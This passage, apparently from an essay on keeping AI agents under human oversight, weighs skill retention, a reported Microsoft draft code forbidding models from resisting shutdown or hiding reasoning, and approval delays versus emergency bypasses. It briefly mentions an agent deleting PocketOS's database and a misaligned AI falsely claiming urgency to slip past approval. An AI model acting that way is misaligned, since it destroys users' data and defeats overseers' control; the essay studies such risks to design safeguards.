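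These measures are of little use if the people involved no longer understand the work. Bainbridge proposed that operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want overseers to do their underlying job regularly without AI, and to rotate between tasks. A software team could have each developer write and review some changes unaided every week. This reduces output, and a firm under competitive pressure will want to stop. Training can also fail to help. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend Bainbridge's irony to the usual remedies, including training and written procedures, and describe how a solution can worsen the problem it was meant to reduce.

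Developers can also try to build restraint into the agent. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) is a draft set of rules for the company's own models. Microsoft intends it to guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft forbids models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The draft also ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail at a task rather than work around a rule, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026).

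An agent that followed this ranking would be less likely to repeat the deletion of PocketOS's database. The other measures would also work better, because a limit is more effective if the agent doesn't look for a way around it. But relying on the agent to follow the ranking is what Carlsmith calls motivation control. A misaligned AI is by definition one whose training did not produce the intended motives, so a company can't count the code as a separate barrier against it.

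### What delay costs

Westbrook's other reason for ending compulsory double-checks is that delay can also do harm. While a nurse looks for a colleague, one patient waits for pain relief or an urgent antibiotic, and the colleague has to leave another patient. In the Sydney study, each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. If the optional checks caused the lower error rate, nurses spent about 80 minutes checking for each error they prevented. The compulsory checks took about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital and had no measurable effect.

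Delays can also be dangerous in software. Slow adoption kept the XZ backdoor off most servers, but a rule that delayed every release by a month would also delay fixes for serious flaws, giving attackers another month to exploit them. If an agent could restore a failed hospital system in one minute, waiting twenty minutes for approval might be more dangerous than letting it act without approval.

One way to reduce this harm is to require approval for starting things but not for stopping them. An agent could immediately cut its own permissions, disconnect a suspicious account or halt a payment, but would need approval to reverse any of these. Relays on power grids already disconnect damaged lines without human approval. Some stops are harmful, such as switching off a ventilator or a security log, so people would have to list the exceptions in advance.

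Organisations will also want a way to bypass the delay in an emergency. A misaligned AI could describe anything as urgent, so this would quickly become its easiest route. Organisations could keep the route usable in a crisis without leaving it open to the AI by requiring a named person to declare the emergency and somebody else to review every declaration the next day.

How much a waiting period slows a job also depends on where it falls. A job with five irreversible steps in sequence takes ten days longer if each step has to wait 48 hours. If a person approves all five in one plan and a single 48-hour wait covers them, the job takes two days longer, and the approver can see their combined effect.
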